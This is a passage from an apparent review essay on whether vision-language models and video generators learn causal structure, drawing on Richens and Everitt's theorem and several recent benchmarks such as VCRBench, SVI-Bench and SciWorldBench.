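VLMs also learn from many videos of people doing things. Someone who opens a tap intervenes on it, and the water follows. But such footage is as informative as an experiment only if people's choices are unrelated to whatever else affects the outcome. In the example of the two balls, a person sets the red ball's speed but adjusts it to the hidden mass, so the average from the videos is still misleading. People's choices are probably close to unrelated in this way for taps and cups, but much less so in sport, where players choose their moves according to what the opponent is about to do. Text adds instructions, warnings, reports of actual experiments and accounts of what went wrong when somebody skipped a step.

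Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, address the question by studying an agent's behaviour. The agent makes one decision from what it can observe and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of its environment. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable or shifting it by a set amount, and tells the agent what changed. The agent's regret is the difference between its expected score and the best possible expected score.

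Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has no regret under any such change, or any random mixture of changes, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the score. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph.

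The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the agent bets on whether the blue ball will reach a line, which it never does unless the red ball hits it. A machine rolls the red ball with probability *p* and otherwise leaves it still. If a roll sends the blue ball over the line with probability *θ*, a good bettor switches from "no" to "yes" when

*pθ* = 1/2.

An agent that switches at *p* = 0.625 reveals that *θ* is 0.8. An outsider who knows enough of these switching points, for enough different changes, can recover the whole model.

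The result holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are finely tuned. It requires that the best decision depends on the environment and that the decision does not alter the environment. A VLM that answers questions about a finished video meets the second requirement. A robot that moves things does not, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this requirement.

### Why neither theorem settles the matter

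The causal hierarchy theorem applies to a learner that has only observations, and a VLM has more than that. Aloe, the network without a causal module, learned from counterfactual questions whose answers a physics engine had computed by rerunning the scenes. Those answers are information from the third level of the hierarchy, the counterfactual one, so the theorem sets no limit on what Aloe could learn from them. The theorem also rules out only determining every causal answer with certainty, which a benchmark doesn't require. A model can score well by guessing well about the kinds of change that usually come up.

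Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret under every local change to every relevant variable. CLEVRER tests only one kind of change, the removal of an object, in one kind of scene, so a high score falls far short of that requirement. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer changes to imply only partial causal knowledge.

A low score doesn't prove the opposite either. Richens and Everitt also show that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions, but a VLM might have one and still misread the video or fail to use that model. "Learned a causal model" here means that an outsider could extract the model from the agent's decisions, even if nothing in the network looks like a causal graph. The two theorems are compatible because an agent can only adapt this well if its training data contain enough information to identify the causal relations.

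### What each explanation predicts

The remaining way to decide is by experiment. The explanations for a descriptive-causal gap make different predictions about what would help.

| Explanation | Prediction | Separating test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing causal structure | Errors remain when the model has all the facts and little to calculate | Supply a correct written list of events and states, without saying what caused what |
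| Faulty perception | Most errors disappear once the facts are correct | Supply the same list |
| Imprecise simulation | Errors grow with the length of the chain, and questions about object states suffer less | Compare a list of the original events with a rerun of the altered scene |
| Shortcuts and scoring | The gap changes with the wording and the answer format | Use one format for all types, blind runs, and pairs of cases with opposite answers |

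The simulator studies on CLEVRER did not compare a list with a rerun, so their large gains do not distinguish between these explanations.

Shortcuts can also hide a lack of causal structure. *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?* (2025) discusses a multiple-choice question about why a person in a picture is holding on to a rope. One wrong answer mentions train tracks, which are not in the picture. Two others describe the person tying the rope to something and climbing over the boat, neither of which is happening. A model that recognises objects and activities can rule out all three and answer correctly without knowing what the rope is for.

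The written list must not contain the causal relation. In *CCRV-Bench* (2026), a still-image test, models did better when given a reference text containing the cause, the mechanism and the outcome. The paper acknowledges that this control does not isolate the ability to discover causes in a picture. It shows only that the models can use a causal relation once they have been given it.

### Giving models the events in writing

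In *VCRBench*, Sarkar and Etemad (2025) cut videos of everyday tasks, such as making lemonade, into clips, shuffled them, and asked models to put them back in order. The benchmark has 365 videos with about four steps each, and only a completely correct order counts. People got 96.4% right, and random guessing would get 7.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a freely downloadable model, got 29.0%.

Sarkar and Etemad then split the task in two. The model described each clip in a sentence before ordering the descriptions without seeing the video. This raised its score to 49.9%, or 54.2% when it described one clip at a time. Showing it the video again during the second step lowered the score from 49.9% to 46.6%. The model wrote the descriptions itself, so it had been able to extract most of the information it needed from the video but had not used that information when it did the whole task at once.

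They conclude that models recognise individual events but fail to connect them, which overstates how well the models recognise events. Most models identified about 80% of the clips correctly when they could choose from three descriptions. At that rate, a model would recognise all the clips of a four-step task only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time, and it would probably do worse without the three options. Perception errors could therefore explain much of the shortfall that remained after the split. A causal parrot, a model that only repeats causal facts from its training text, would do well on this task, since many recipes mention cutting a lemon before squeezing it.

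Pan, Yi and colleagues (2026) built *SVI-Bench* from broadcasts of basketball, football and ice hockey. For some tasks, they replaced the video with written descriptions of the events from the official match logs, so that the model had correct facts instead of its own reading of the video. The table shows how this affected GPT-5.2. The human scores come from people with at least five years of experience in the sport.

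| Task | With video | With correct event list | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining strategy (0 to 5) | 2.06 | 2.46 | 4.2 |
| Forecasting what happens next | 38.2% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Searching a large archive for an answer | 4.6% | 54.0% | – |

Giving the models the list of shots, passes, fouls and substitutions closed slightly less than a fifth of their gap with people on both explaining and forecasting. This is better evidence against faulty perception than the VCRBench result, because the facts in the list were correct. It is still not conclusive, since the list leaves out much of what the players without the ball are doing, which may be why a defence collapses. The reference explanations also come from commentators and match reports, and a different explanation might be just as good.

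Pan and colleagues describe a "capability cliff" from perception to reasoning, but the 74% perception score comes from a small model that they had trained on these sports. GPT-5.2 got only 52.9% of the questions about short clips right, 23 points below people, and it was 21 points below people on forecasting. GPT-5.2 therefore shows no cliff between the two tasks when its scores are compared with people's.

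Giving models written facts helped a great deal on CaST-Bench but hardly at all on EMBER-Bench. This may be because models had to pick out the events that mattered from EMBER-Bench's plain log themselves, as with SVI-Bench's log.

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Without Engagement*, gave 17 models a video together with a written list of its events, and asked which of them had caused the last one. The models did not have to recognise the events themselves, but on average they found only 33.9% of the true causes. A human score on the same lists would show how much of the shortfall comes from disagreement over what counts as a cause. When Liang and colleagues replaced the video with blank frames, 15 of the 17 models scored higher. (The measure does not penalise wrong choices, so a model can raise its score by ticking more events.)

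In another condition, the list also included causes that never happened in the video. GPT-5 wrote these false causes, and Liang and colleagues kept those that a language model rated as more likely than the true ones. The models found only about 3.8% of the true causes in this condition, even though their descriptions of the clips scored 7.3 out of 10 on average.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models fail at combining the video with the text, since they could describe the video. The invented causes support this, although relying on a list it has been given is not absurd for a model. The models still seem to have some causal knowledge, because a plausible cause could mislead them only if they had learned what usually causes what. They failed to check that knowledge against the clip, which is close to what Zečević and colleagues would expect.

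In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a study of intuitive visual reasoning, about 6% of 8,573 errors by 24 models were wrong conclusions from correct facts. In the other 94%, the model misread something the scene shows or failed to notice something it only implies. Noticing what a scene implies often takes inference, so not all of the 94% are clearly errors of perception. If a model doesn't realise that a person is about to slip, that could be classed as a missed cue or as missing causal knowledge. On video, 57% of the errors were failures to notice something implied.

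### Do video generators produce causally correct futures?

A video generator that continues a scene from its first frame has to produce the consequences of whatever is in it, and so far generators don't do this reliably. If they did, it would be a good sign that training on video alone can teach causal structure.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, tested nine freely downloadable video generators on 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off a chain of others, such as a row of falling dominoes. They gave each generator a scene's first frame and a text prompt, then compared the motion in the generated video with that in the simulation, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). When the prompt described only the starting situation, the average overlap was 0.194 when only the location of the motion counted and 0.043 when its timing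 counted too.

Giving the models a text that spelled out the main chain of events removed most of the need to work out what would happen. With this text, the generated videos satisfied 33% of the questions about the events, up from 19%, but their overlap in place and time rose only from 0.043 to 0.067. Allowing the generated motion to be early, late or unevenly paced raised the overlap to 0.104. These low overlap scores are hard to interpret without a reference point. A slight difference at the start of a chain of collisions can change everything after it, so two runs of the simulator with slightly different starting positions might not match well either.

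Li and colleagues also compared the videos that the nine models generated for 225 pairs of scenes. Within each pair, they deleted, moved or resized an object, or changed its mass. A generator with the right causal structure would change whatever depends on that object and keep everything else the same. The models did neither well. Some pairs of videos were nearly identical when the change should have made a difference, and others differed in the wrong places.

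In a sample of 90 videos, 84.4% first went wrong because the scene did not stay consistent or an expected event did not occur. Li and colleagues call these failures foundational and separate them from failures in the causal process, such as events in the wrong order. One object melting into another is clearly a failure of scene consistency, but a domino that stays upright after being hit may well be a causal error, and it also counts as an event that did not occur. The 84.4% is therefore an upper limit on the share of videos whose first error was not causal.

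*What-If World* (2026) also compared pairs of generated videos in which one physical detail differs. In most of the pairs that failed to show the physical difference, both videos ended the same way. *SciWorldBench* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in the newest commercial generators. The two experiments in each of its 222 pairs differ in one condition. For example, an orange floats in its peel and sinks without it. Seedance 2.5, the best of ten models, showed the right outcome in 53.8% of individual videos but got both videos right in only 24.8% of pairs. It showed the same outcome in both videos in 55.7% of the pairs with clear outcomes, and the other models did so more often.

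Yang and colleagues could also compare a model's written predictions with the outcomes it generated, because two of the generators, Cosmos3-Super and Cosmos3-Nano, can answer in text. Cosmos3-Super predicted both outcomes correctly in writing for 63.1% of the pairs, but generated both correctly for 9.0%. When the prompt stated the right outcome, it generated both correctly for only 27.5%.

These three figures allow a rough estimate of where the model fails. If it always used what it could predict in writing, and its ability to draw an outcome were unrelated to its ability to predict it, it would get both videos right in

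0.631 × 0.275 ≈ 0.17

of the pairs. The actual figure is about half of that. Most of the fall from 63% to 9% is therefore a problem of drawing a known outcome, and a smaller part may come from not using the prediction. A generator's wrong video is poor evidence that the model lacks the causal relation, since this one could often state it in words.
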